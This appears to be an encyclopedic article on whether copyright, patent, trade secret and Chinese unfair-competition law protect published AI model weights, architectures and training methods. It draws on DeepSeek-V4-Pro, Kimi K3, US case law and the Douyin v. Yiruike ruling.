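# Copyright and patent protection of released AI model weights and training methods

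## What a release contains and which rights could apply

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what the model outputs. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them for anyone to download. People with enough hardware can then run the model themselves, alter it and learn from it, and the developer has no technical means of taking back the downloaded copies.

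It is less clear whether the developer has legal means to limit what recipients do with a published model. The two main bodies of law that might provide them are copyright, which protects expression such as prose, pictures and program code, and patent law, which gives patent owners exclusive rights in techniques. Trade secret law mostly stops applying on publication, because it protects information only while the holder keeps it confidential.

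How these rules apply to trained models remains unsettled in much of the world, and open models are now good enough for the answer to matter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open models were about four months behind the best closed models in September 2026. Part of the difficulty is that a release can include weights, data, code and documentation, each with "a different legal character", according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. It therefore helps to identify the components of a release before applying any law to it.

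### From data to weights

The example throughout is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek published a preview in April 2026, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists an official version that supersedes it. The figures here are for the preview, which DeepSeek (2026) describes in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4*.

A model's architecture is the arrangement of mathematical operations that use its weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes text through 61 layers. Each layer contains 384 small networks called experts, six of which process any given token (a word or fragment of a word), and one more expert that processes every token. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 49 billion of them for each token.

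Before training, the weights hold arbitrary starting values and the model outputs noise. Training code then feeds the model text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For each weight, the code works out which way a small change would reduce the loss, and makes that change. In its simplest form the update is

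$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. DeepSeek used a more elaborate rule called Muon for most of the weights, with a peak learning rate of $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$. It trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which works out at roughly 350,000 updates or more.

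DeepSeek further trained separate versions of the model for mathematics, coding and other domains, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and the training code adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek then trained a single model to imitate all of these specialized versions. The term "training method" covers every procedure that produces or changes weights, including the update rule and the order of the stages.

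DeepSeek's engineers chose the architecture, the data and the training method, and the training process then computed the value of each weight. Much of the legal argument over weights depends on the fact that nobody picks these values individually.

### What developers publish and what they keep

DeepSeek stores most of the expert weights in four bits each and most of the others in eight, so the download is more than 800 gigabytes. Kimi K3, a rival Chinese model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion weights, takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

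A release also contains what a recipient needs to run the weights. DeepSeek's repository has an inference folder, with instructions for converting the weights and chatting with the model, and scripts that turn messages into the model's input format. It offers both the finished model and the "base" version from before the later stages of training. DeepSeek applies the MIT licence to both the weights and the code. This permissive licence allows almost any use on condition that recipients keep the notices.

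DeepSeek did not release the training data. Its report gives little detail about the data beyond broad categories (mathematics, code, web pages, long documents). According to the separate model card from DeepSeek (2026), the pre-training material was either public or licensed from data providers, and the question-and-answer pairs for the later stages came from DeepSeek's research team, with a small portion possibly based on user input. The repository's documentation does not include code for repeating the training run. A reader can learn a great deal from the report about how DeepSeek trained the model, but could not reproduce it from the release.

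Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) observe in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that most open models come without their training code and data. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of the data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 that were not closed qualified as open source AI. Fuller releases are technically possible. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code for a national model. One obstacle is legal. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that developers often train on data they cannot share.

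Moonshot AI was more open than DeepSeek with its code and less open with its weights. *Kimi K3 Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, a third-party inventory by Diogenes, lists six engineering repositories under permissive licences, including the platform that ran the model's practice tasks during reinforcement learning. The weights have a stricter licence. Its text, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, defines "the Software" to include weights, parameters, configuration files, inference and training code, and documentation. This definition settles what the licence covers, but it doesn't determine whether weights count as software under copyright law.

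Lawyers have no agreed definition of an "open" model (Legal 500, *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI*, 2026). Here, "open-weight release" means publishing a model's weights for download, with or without the data, code and methods used to produce them.

### Copyright, patents and trade secrets side by side

The basic rules are old and, at this level of generality, similar across the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and China.

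| | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Original expression, including program code | A new and non-obvious product or technique | Information that is valuable because it is secret |
| How it arises | Automatically, on creation | By application, examination and grant | By taking reasonable steps to keep the secret |
| How long it lasts | Usually the author's life plus 70 years (plus 50 in China); company-owned works often have other terms | Usually 20 years from filing, subject to renewal fees | As long as the secrecy does |
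| What it forbids | Copying, adapting, distributing or communicating the work to the public | Making, using, selling or importing the invention | Taking the secret by improper means; using or revealing it in breach of a duty |
| Independent creation | Full defence | Generally no defence | Full defence |
| Territory | National laws, which treaties extend to foreign works almost everywhere | Only where an office has granted the patent | National laws |
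| Disclosure | Not necessary | Compulsory, in enough detail for a skilled reader to carry out the invention | Fatal to the right |

Copyright protects only expression. The United States statute excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation", and the TRIPS Agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, contains a similar exclusion. Copyright therefore allows an engineer to read a description of a training method and write new code that carries it out, but it forbids copying the original code or the wording of the description.

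A patent covers the method itself, but only as defined in its claims, which are numbered sentences that set out what others may not make, use or sell. Someone must generally carry out every element of a claim to infringe it, so a rival who skips one step of a claimed five-step method does not infringe that claim. The invention must also be of a kind that can be patented, a condition called patent eligibility that is particularly hard for software-like inventions to meet.

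In exchange for a patent, the applicant has to explain the invention publicly, and patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. An invention has to be new on the day of filing. Under European rules, it is not new if the laboratory has already described it in a published technical report, whereas American law lets inventors file up to a year after their own disclosure. Once DeepSeek has described a technique publicly, patent offices should refuse an application from a rival who thinks of it later.

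Trade secrecy requires the least from its owner and gives the weakest protection. It does not stop a competitor from discovering the secret independently or by reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product, though a contract may separately forbid reverse engineering. This protection is often enough for a closed developer, because outsiders never have the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up secrecy in them and in whatever others can learn by examining them. It can still keep its data, training code and unpublished failed experiments secret.

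### Two laboratories, one technique

While training V4, DeepSeek ran into sudden jumps in the loss. It traced them to extreme values in the expert networks, which the mechanism that assigns tokens to experts seemed to make worse. Its fix, called Anticipatory Routing, uses the current weights $\theta_t$ for the main computation at step $t$ but assigns tokens to experts using the weights from some steps earlier, $\theta_{t-\Delta t}$. Training runs about 20 per cent slower in this mode, so DeepSeek's system switches it on only when a jump occurs. DeepSeek says it does not fully understand why the fix works.

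Suppose DeepSeek held a valid United States patent claim to this technique. A laboratory in California that has never seen the report runs into the same jumps in its own training, finds the same remedy after some weeks of experimenting, and writes its own code.

The laboratory has not infringed copyright, because it copied nothing, and independent creation is a complete defence to a copyright claim. It is not liable under trade secret law either, both because it found the technique alone and because DeepSeek had already published it. But every training run in California that uses the technique infringes the patent. Not knowing about the patent does not make the use lawful, though it may affect how much the laboratory has to pay. American law has a defence for people who were already using an invention commercially, generally at least a year before the patent application, and some other countries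 have similar rules. These defences are narrow, and a laboratory that found the technique second would not normally qualify.

The second laboratory's engineers would not have infringed copyright even if they had read DeepSeek's report and used the idea in their own code. Training the model in a country where DeepSeek held no patent would have infringed neither copyright nor patent.

Independent creation is rarely an issue with weights. Two laboratories can easily invent the same method, but they will not arrive at the same 1.6 trillion numbers, because the result depends on the random starting values, the training data and its order. If one laboratory's weights match another's, somebody copied them. A right against copying would therefore suit weights well enough, if copyright covers them at all.

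### Which right attaches to which part

The next table shows how these rules apply to a typical release if the developer applied for any patent in time. In a typical release, the developer publishes the weights, inference code and a technical report but withholds the training data and training code.

| Part of the release | Copyright | Patent | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Disputed | Unlikely | Unlikely |
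| Architecture | Unlikely | Disputed | Unlikely |
| Training method | Unlikely | Disputed | Likely, for steps the developer never disclosed |
| Training code | Likely | Disputed | Likely, while unpublished |
| Inference code | Likely | Disputed | Unlikely |
| Data | Likely, but much of it belongs to others | Unlikely | Likely, for the selection and filtering |
| Technical report | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

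Copyright in the weights is the most contested entry in the table. Dolan told TechTarget that a weights file is just data and contains no copyrightable work. Chae and colleagues also think protection is unlikely because copyright requires a human author, though they acknowledge that there is no settled precedent. In the same row, "unlikely" under patents refers to a claim to the numbers themselves. A patent on the method that produced the weights may still affect people who use them.

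For both kinds of code, copyright covers the program as its engineers wrote it, while a patent could cover what the program does. The patent entries for code therefore match those for architecture and training method. It is open to argument whether an office should grant such patents and whether they would survive in court. DeepSeek also has copyright in the text and diagrams of its technical report, but readers may use the ideas in it unless a patent prevents them.

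Some licence drafters now cover several rights at once instead of trying to determine which one applies. OpenMDW, a model licence that the Linux Foundation developed with Amazon, Meta and others, grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights over whatever the publisher chooses to release.

### The four routes by which capability spreads

A model's capability spreads when other people become able to do what the model can do. After a release, this can happen in four main ways, which use different parts of the release.

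Running the weights is the quickest way to use a release. The recipient copies the file onto suitable machines and uses the model unmodified, either internally or as a service to customers. On the day Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies that host the model they want. The recipient needs the weights, inference code and expensive hardware, but does not need to know how the developer trained the model.

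Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights for a new purpose. The recipient applies the same kind of update to the published weights as in the original training, but uses its own data, such as medical records or code in a particular style. This changes the weights, but most of the resulting model's ability still comes from the original training. A base version such as DeepSeek's is useful for fine-tuning because the developer has not yet trained it to be a finished assistant.

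In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher) until it acquires similar abilities. DeepSeek used the technique internally to merge its specialists, minimising a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_v p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

Here $v$ ranges over the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to each token being next. The sum is zero when the two agree exactly. Anyone who has downloaded the teacher can compute all of its probabilities. A customer of a closed model typically gets only the text, which carries less information but can be enough to learn from, so distillation does not require an open-weight release, though a release makes it easier. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*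 reports that Anthropic and United States officials have accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of American models such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic never published the weights of that model. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights.

A laboratory that trains a new model by the same methods takes only knowledge from the release. It gathers its own data, pays for its own computing and produces weights that share no numbers with the original. DeepSeek's report would save it much trial and error, since the report gives layer counts, learning rates, batch sizes and two remedies for unstable training. DeepSeek worked this way too, taking Muon and several other components from earlier published research. Kimi K3, which came out three months after V4, has a similar final training stage. By Diogenes' account, Moonshot AI trained nine specialist versions by reinforcement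 learning and then distilled them into one model. The resemblance doesn't establish that Moonshot AI learned this from DeepSeek, since both could have drawn on the same earlier papers. Where Moonshot AI got the procedure would make no difference in copyright, and a patent owner with a claim to the procedure would not have to prove its source either.

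## Whether United States copyright covers the weights

The United States Copyright Act protects "original works of authorship" once their authors have fixed them in a tangible form. A weights file is fixed as soon as someone saves it to disk. Authorship and originality are harder to show, because copyright requires a human author and at least a little creativity. It also excludes procedures and methods, however creative. Most weights probably fail the authorship requirement, but no United States court appears to have ruled on the question as of late 2026.

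Whether copyright covers the weights matters most to people who run or fine-tune a released model. Anyone who hosts Kimi K3 or fine-tunes DeepSeek-V4-Pro has to copy the weights. If copyright covers them, that person needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions to it. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Copyright in the weights doesn't affect a laboratory that only borrows the training methods.

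Princeton computer scientist Peter Henderson and Stanford law professor Mark Lemley argue in detail in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that weights are "likely to be unprotectable in most cases". This section starts with the simplest case, a raw pretrained model, and then covers models that a developer has fine-tuned on its own writing or edited by hand.

### Human authorship

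The Copyright Office based its position on AI on the pictures and text that models produce. In guidance from March 2023, it compared a user's prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the user can expect the poem to mention copyright and be recognisably Shakespearean, but the model determines the rhymes and the words of each line. The Office therefore does not consider the user the poem's author.

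The U.S. Copyright Office kept to this position in a longer report in January 2025. According to its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can protect a model's output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Repeated prompting does not help meet this requirement. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that the Office likened it to a "sweat of the brow" argument, the idea that hard work alone earns a copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in 1991.

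The leading court decision is *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which Judge Millett wrote for the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture, naming his software, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed. Millett pointed out that the Copyright Act refers to an author's lifespan, heirs, nationality and signature, and treats machines as tools that authors use. She concluded that the Act, read as a whole, requires a human author. The D.C. Circuit denied a rehearing, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case on 2 March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court remains free to consider the human authorship requirement in a later case.

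*Thaler* has limited bearing on weights because a developer would name its engineers, not its training code, as the authors. It would claim to own their work as their employer, which American law allows. Thaler argued late in the case that he was the author himself because he had made and used the machine, but the court declined to consider this because he had not raised it in time before the Copyright Office. Millett also wrote that the human author of a work can be the person who "created, operated, or used" the AI, which a developer's lawyers could quote in support of a claim to weights.

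Henderson and Lemley think that the Office's reasoning about prompts carries over to weights. A prompt tells a model what kind of picture to make, and the model determines the details. Engineers similarly decide on the data and the training method, and the training process determines the numbers. Henderson and Lemley consider the engineers' control to be at least as abstract as the prompter's. They mention researchers who trained models to take particular political viewpoints. To do this, a developer collects text with the right slant and trains the model until its answers lean that way. The developer has chosen the viewpoint, but has not chosen any of the weights. (Copyright would not protect the viewpoint either, because it is an idea.)

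The best argument that model weights have human authors compares training to photography. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light, even though the camera then formed the image. Training a large model involves many more decisions than taking a portrait. DeepSeek's engineers chose the mix of data, the training objective for each stage, and dozens of hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate). It seems odd to treat a photographer as an author for an afternoon's work but not a team of engineers who spent months making these decisions.

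But copyright depends on the kind of decisions a person made, not the number. Sarony made his to control how the photograph would look, and they are visible in it. DeepSeek presumably chose its learning rate because the model trained well at that rate, and nobody had a view about how the resulting numbers should look. The engineers' decisions also determined almost none of the specific numbers in the file, since different random starting values would have changed them throughout. The argument against human authorship therefore looks strong for a raw pretrained model.

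Its weak point is that it borrows from the Copyright Office's view of prompts, which might be wrong. Courts owe no deference to agency guidance, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) points out, and one court is now considering whether the Office has gone too far. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney and sued when the Office refused to register it. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Allen, too, relies on the comparison with a camera. Both sides have asked the federal court in Colorado for judgment without a trial, and the case was still pending on 25 November 2026, according to Myers (2026), in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?*

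A win for Allen would help developers, though perhaps not by much. He used prompts to try to control how the picture looked, but engineers make no comparable attempt to control the values of the weights. A court could therefore accept Allen's authorship of the picture and still reject a developer's authorship of the weights.

### Procedures and methods of operation

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act excludes procedures and methods of operation from copyright, whatever form they take and even when the work clearly has a human author. Henderson and Lemley describe weights as, in effect, the procedure by which a model turns inputs into outputs. They also cite *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), in which a federal appeals court held that copyright does not cover the elements of a program that are "necessarily incidental to its function".

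The way training works supports them. Apart from what remains of its random starting value, a weight has its value only because that value helps the model predict better.

Developers do have an answer. Courts are more willing to protect a piece of software when its author could have written it in other ways, because protection then leaves rivals free to achieve the same function differently. Weights have an enormous number of functional equivalents. The order of the 384 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, is arbitrary. An engineer can shuffle them, adjust the component that assigns tokens to experts, and get a model that does the same thing. The number of possible orders in one layer is

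$$384! = 384 \times 383 \times \dots \times 1 > 10^{800}$$

and the model has 61 layers. A developer could say that its file is one expression of the function among countless others, and that it claims a right only in this one.

The argument has some force against the claim that the function dictates the numbers, but it does not show that the weights have an author, because nobody chose this arrangement over the alternatives. Henderson and Lemley also concede that most software cases on section 102(b) concern people who copied one functional element, such as an interface, and wrote the rest themselves. People who download weights copy the whole file. The lack of a human author is therefore probably a more secure ground for denying protection than section 102(b).

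### The comparison with object code

The strongest objection to Henderson and Lemley's conclusion comes from ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the processor executes. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a rival computer maker had copied Apple's operating system, and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that copyright protects object code even though it is not meant for human readers. The court also rejected the argument that an operating system is an unprotected method of operation, because Apple was claiming the instructions, not the method they carried out.

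Like object code, weights are numbers in a file that a machine produced and people can't read, and their only purpose is to make a computer do something. They might also fit the statutory definition of a computer program, which covers instructions that a computer uses "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result.

Henderson and Lemley reply that object code gets its protection from the source code, an original text that a programmer wrote and a compiler translated, whereas weights are not translated from any such text. A copy of the object code is therefore a copy of the programmer's work in another form, much as a translated novel is still the novelist's work.

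The reply depends on a model having nothing that counts as source code. The training code is one candidate, since engineers wrote it, but a weights file is not a translation of it. Running the same code on different data would produce completely different weights, and nobody could recover the code from the weights the way an engineer can partly recover source code from object code.

The other candidate is the training data, which some engineers think of as what they "compile" into a model. This comparison is better because the data largely determines what the model can do. However, it does little to help the developer of a raw pretrained model, because if the weights are a translation of the data, their authors are the people who wrote the web pages and books, and most of that writing is not the developer's.

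### The selection of training data

A developer that did not write its training data might still have selected it creatively. Copyright can protect a collection of material that belongs to other people, or to nobody, if the selection or arrangement is original. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied listings from a telephone company's directory. The Supreme Court held that an alphabetical list of all the subscribers in an area lacked even the small amount of creativity that copyright requires. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, under which the money and labour spent on the directory could have earned it protection. By the same reasoning, the cost of a training run gives a developer no claim to copyright in the weights.

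Henderson and Lemley doubt that most training datasets would pass this test. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and remove low-quality pages with automatic filters. Taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley argue that any right a developer has in its dataset covers only deliberate, individual filtering decisions. Developers also make other choices, such as the ratio of mathematics to code, but they usually judge these by the resulting model's performance, which raises the problem with functional choices again.

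A right in the dataset would also have to extend to the weights, which is harder to establish. A copy infringes copyright in a collection only if it reproduces enough of the original selection or arrangement. The weights do not list the documents that the developer selected. Some documents influence them heavily and others hardly at all, depending on the architecture, the order of training and the rest of the data. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a model will rarely be similar enough to its dataset, or to a particular work in it, to count as an adaptation. Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), writing mainly about European law in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, call it an open question whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters gives the trainers authorship of the weights.

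### Weights as a compressed copy

Developers could also compare weights to an MP3 file. An encoding program computes the numbers in an MP3, and no musician chose them or could read them. Copying the file without permission still infringes the copyright in the song, because the Copyright Act covers works that people can perceive only with the help of a machine. On this argument, it should not matter that training software computed the weights.

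Franceschelli and colleagues similarly compare a model to a zipped file. In their account, training compresses the data into the weights, the inference code decompresses it, and the user's prompt works as a key that determines which part comes out. They stress that the compression loses information. By their figures, the text used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about 230 times as many bits as the model's weights. An MP3 is commonly about a tenth the size of the original recording. A player can turn any MP3 back into something very close to the song, whereas a model can reproduce only some passages of its training data accurately.

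Even if a court accepted the comparison between a raw pretrained model and an MP3, it would not give the developer a copyright in the weights. Copyright in an MP3 belongs to the people who made the music, and encoding the file creates no new right. If the model is a compressed copy of its training data, the rights in it belong to the people who created that data, and the developer may be infringing them. Henderson and Lemley therefore think developers are unlikely to make this argument in court. Copyright owners already make it in their lawsuits against AI companies.

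### Fine-tuned and hand-edited models

Developers have a better case for copyright when they wrote the training data or set some of the weights themselves. The table compares three versions of a model: the raw pretrained model, the model after fine-tuning on text its developer wrote, and the model after an engineer edited some of the weights by hand.

| Argument for copyright | Raw pretrained model | Fine-tuned on the developer's own text | Edited by hand |
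|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers chose the data, objectives and hyperparameters | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| A person chose the numbers | No | No | Possible, for the edited numbers |
| Weights are like object code | Weak, because the developer wrote no source text | Slightly better, because the developer wrote some of the text | Weak |
| The developer selected the data creatively | Weak | Plausible for the dataset, doubtful for the weights | Weak |
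| The weights contain a compressed copy of a protected work | Helps other authors | Possible, for text the model can reproduce | Helps other authors |

A company that pays its staff to write ten thousand example answers for fine-tuning a released model owns the copyright in those answers. Franceschelli and colleagues also think that a fine-tuning dataset for a specific domain is more likely than a web-scale one to qualify for protection as a collection. If the fine-tuned model has memorised some of the answers and can reproduce them word for word when given the right prompt, the weights arguably contain copies of them, so anyone who copies the weights file would also copy those answers.

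This may be the best basis for a copyright claim over a weights file, but it would protect very little. The company would have rights in the memorised answers but not in the tone, knowledge or skill that the model acquired from them. A recipient might be able to remove the memorised text by training the model further, because models can completely lose material from earlier training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Henderson and Lemley consider a developer that deliberately makes a model memorise its own text, and they call the argument "technically dubious". A recipient who copied the file unaltered would still have to answer the claim, perhaps by arguing fair use.

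Editing weights by hand is closer to what the Copyright Office has accepted for pictures. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), the Office believes that some works will be original enough when a user selects parts of a generated image and regenerates them with new prompts. PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted* reports that the creator of the image tool Invoke registered copyright in an AI-generated picture in 2025, based on the human contribution to it. An engineer who edits weights might hope for the same treatment.

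Engineers rarely choose the new weights themselves, even when they edit a model. They typically specify the behaviour they want, such as naming a new prime minister, and a program computes the changes to the weights. If an engineer did type in the numbers, they would be chosen for their effect on the model, and section 102(b) would be an obstacle to copyright. Henderson and Lemley add that such edits affect only a small part of a model's behaviour, while automated training produces the rest.

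Editing a model's weights could protect little of the model, because a copyright in an altered work covers only what the author added. In a far-fetched example, an engineer could overwrite a few thousand weights with numbers that spell out a poem in a standard text code. Copyright would protect the poem but not the other weights. A recipient could set the poem's numbers to zero and keep the rest of the model, which would probably work about as well as before.

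### Why copyright in the inference code does not fill the gap

Running a model's weights requires inference code, which engineers write like other software. Henderson and Lemley regard this code as the part of a release that copyright is most likely to protect. A developer might therefore hope to control the model by making the code's licence conditional on how people use the weights.

This works only against people who need the developer's code, and few do. Inference code is fairly simple, and programmers usually design it to be interchangeable, so many programs can load the same weights. A recipient who dislikes the licence can switch to another program. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in a preprint of *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, say that anyone who has the weights can usually rewrite the software easily, although very small differences can sometimes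 stop the model from working as expected. A technical report like DeepSeek's makes the rewriting even easier.

A developer could publish its weights in an unusual format that only its own program can read. Henderson and Lemley expect users to work out the format and write a compatible program. They think *Google v. Oracle* (2021) would protect these users. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Google made fair use of the Java programming platform when it copied part of Java's interface for its own software. Those facts were rather different from decoding a weights file, so the case does not guarantee that users would be protected. Even if the developer won, its right would cover one way of reading the weights, and another engineer could try to find a different one.

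Training code gives a developer even less control over recipients, because nobody needs it to run a model that is already trained.

### Rulings, registrations and one attempt at enforcement

The lack of a court ruling is not surprising, since developers have rarely tried to enforce copyright in weights. Meta came closest in March 2023, when it sent takedown notices about unofficial copies of its first Llama model. American law lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material without going to court first. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices, so no judge had to decide whether Meta had a copyright. In August 2026, Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) described courts and regulators as still working through intellectual property questions about open-weight models.

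The Copyright Office also has no well-known decision about weights. The refusals that Henderson and Lemley list are all about pictures, including Thaler's and Allen's. It is less certain that the Office has never registered a weights file, because it normally grants registrations without publishing reasons, and a developer could have included weights in an application for a computer program. Such a registration would not show that the Office had considered whether weights have an author.

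The Copyright Office may face the question of whether copyright covers weights before a court does, because American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue over it. The Office's guidance requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material and exclude it from their claim. A developer applying to register its weights would have to decide whether numbers computed by its training code count as AI-generated material.

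## Rights over weights in Europe, the United Kingdom and China

On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided on appeal that one app company had unfairly used the architecture and parameters of another company's model. The court relied on unfair-competition law, not copyright. American courts have apparently not ruled on rights in weights. Two rules with no American equivalent might also cover weights. The European Union gives a special right to people who invest in databases, and the United Kingdom gives copyright to some works with no human author. No court appears to have applied either rule to a trained model.

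### Douyin v. Yiruike

On 15 June 2020, Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, added an effect to its app that turned users' faces into comic characters in real time. Fifty days later, Yiruike added a similar effect to its camera app, B612. The law firm Zhong Lun's *人工智能3.0* (2025) reports that, to build Douyin's model, artists drew comic versions of more than 50,000 photographs of real people, and engineers trained the model on the matching pairs. The engineers had modified the structure of CycleGAN, an openly available model for converting images from one style to another. The model ran on users' phones, so everyone who installed the app received a copy. Experts told the court that a technician could extract and decrypt it.

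The two effects produced very similar pictures from the same photograph, while other companies' apps produced clearly different ones. A Beijing government casebook, 中共北京市委全面依法治市委员会办公室's *科技法治典型案例集*, reports that the pictures even had similar flaws. Technical experts also compared the models and found that they closely matched in structure, convolutional-layer data, resolution and activation functions (the formulas that transform each layer's results). They thought it unlikely that two teams had developed such similar models independently.

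A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image and computes a new value at each position. The parameters that the court listed included the number of data channels going in and out of a layer, the size of the kernel and how far it moves at each step. The legal scholar Liao Huijiao (廖慧姣, 2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, objects that these are settings for training, not the weights that training produces. They determine how many weights a layer has, but not their values. Leaving aside a few added terms called biases, a layer with $C_{in}$ input channels, $C_{out}$ output channels and a $k \times k$ kernel has

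$$C_{in} \times C_{out} \times k^2$$

weights. With 64 channels in, 128 out and a 3 × 3 kernel, that makes 73,728. Two companies could use exactly these settings and not have a single weight in common.

If the experts compared only settings, they had better evidence of a copied architecture than of copied weights. Liao also mentions a suggestion that Yiruike distilled Douyin's model by training on its outputs. Distillation could explain the shared flaws but not the matching layers, since a student model can have a different architecture from its teacher.

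Douyin had to show that Yiruike could have had access to its model and that the two models were substantially the same, much as in a copyright case, but it did not have to prove how Yiruike got the model. Yiruike then had to prove that it had developed its own. It said an outside contractor had done so but could not produce adequate records of the data, training or tuning. The appeal court found it highly probable that Yiruike had used Douyin's structure and parameters directly, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

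### Why Douyin won without copyright

Zhong Lun explains that Douyin claimed copyright in the comic pictures, not in the weights. The trial court rejected the claim. It treated the artists' drawing work as data gathering and the training as toolmaking, neither of which is creation in the copyright sense. The effect could turn a user's photograph into only one picture or a narrow range of pictures, which left no room for human expression. Neither side appealed on this point, so the appeal court did not consider it. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) therefore overstates the ruling when it reports that the appeal court refused to protect the model under copyright law.

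The trial court's view of training would count against a developer that claimed copyright in its weights. Zhong Lun replies that ordinary software is also a tool and still has copyright. It thinks there is a case for protecting a model's structure, which engineers define in code, and a weaker one for protecting the weights, which no programmer chose. But Chinese courts have been more willing than the United States Copyright Office to protect pictures made with AI. The Beijing Internet Court protected one because the user's prompts and choices showed original intellectual effort, while a Suzhou court refused protection where the prompts were simple. Developers could argue that their engineers put in at least as much thought as the user in the Beijing case.

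Douyin won under Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which requires businesses to act in good faith and respect business ethics. Courts apply this article to conduct that no more specific rule covers. The appeal court found that the companies competed directly and that Douyin's investment in the model had earned it a legitimate advantage. It also held that AI companies recognise an ethical rule against using another company's trained structure and parameters without permission. The court found that Yiruike had broken this rule and that the effect it offered was a close enough substitute to draw users away from Douyin. It added that tolerating such free-riding would weaken the incentive to innovate.

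Liao objects that the court never properly explained the source of the ethical rule. If Yiruike extracted the model from an app that anyone could lawfully install, that was reverse engineering, which Chinese trade secret law allows. Zhong Lun therefore thinks Douyin was prudent not to bring a trade secret claim. Article 2 gave Douyin protection that trade secret law probably would not have, without the time limits and exceptions that apply to copyright and patents.

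Douyin had asked for 5 million yuan in damages and more than 240,000 yuan in costs. The trial court awarded 1.5 million yuan in damages and 100,000 yuan in costs. According to the Beijing casebook, the court dismissed Douyin's other claims, and the appeal court upheld the judgment. The Supreme People's Court later put the case on its 2025 list of typical unfair-competition cases, which encourages other courts to follow the reasoning but does not bind them.

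### Applying the judgment to published weights

Much of the case against Yiruike depended on the fact that Douyin had never given anyone permission to take its model out of the app. A developer that publishes weights under a permissive licence could not make that argument. DeepSeek, for example, could hardly accuse a competitor of bad faith for hosting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the MIT licence allows it.

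A recipient who breaks a stricter licence can be liable under Article 2 even if the data has no copyright or trade secret protection. The Beijing casebook describes a dispute over 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech, of which the owner had published 200 hours under an open licence. A data company offered the 200 hours for download on its website to attract members. It argued that it had complied with the licence's conditions, which covered attribution and non-commercial use. The Beijing Internet Court held that the dataset had no copyright, because its selection and arrangement were not original, and was no longer a trade secret, because the owner had published it. The court still found a breach of Article 2, treating compliance with the open licence as an important test of business ethics. It awarded 100,000 yuan plus 2,300 yuan in costs, and the appeal court agreed.

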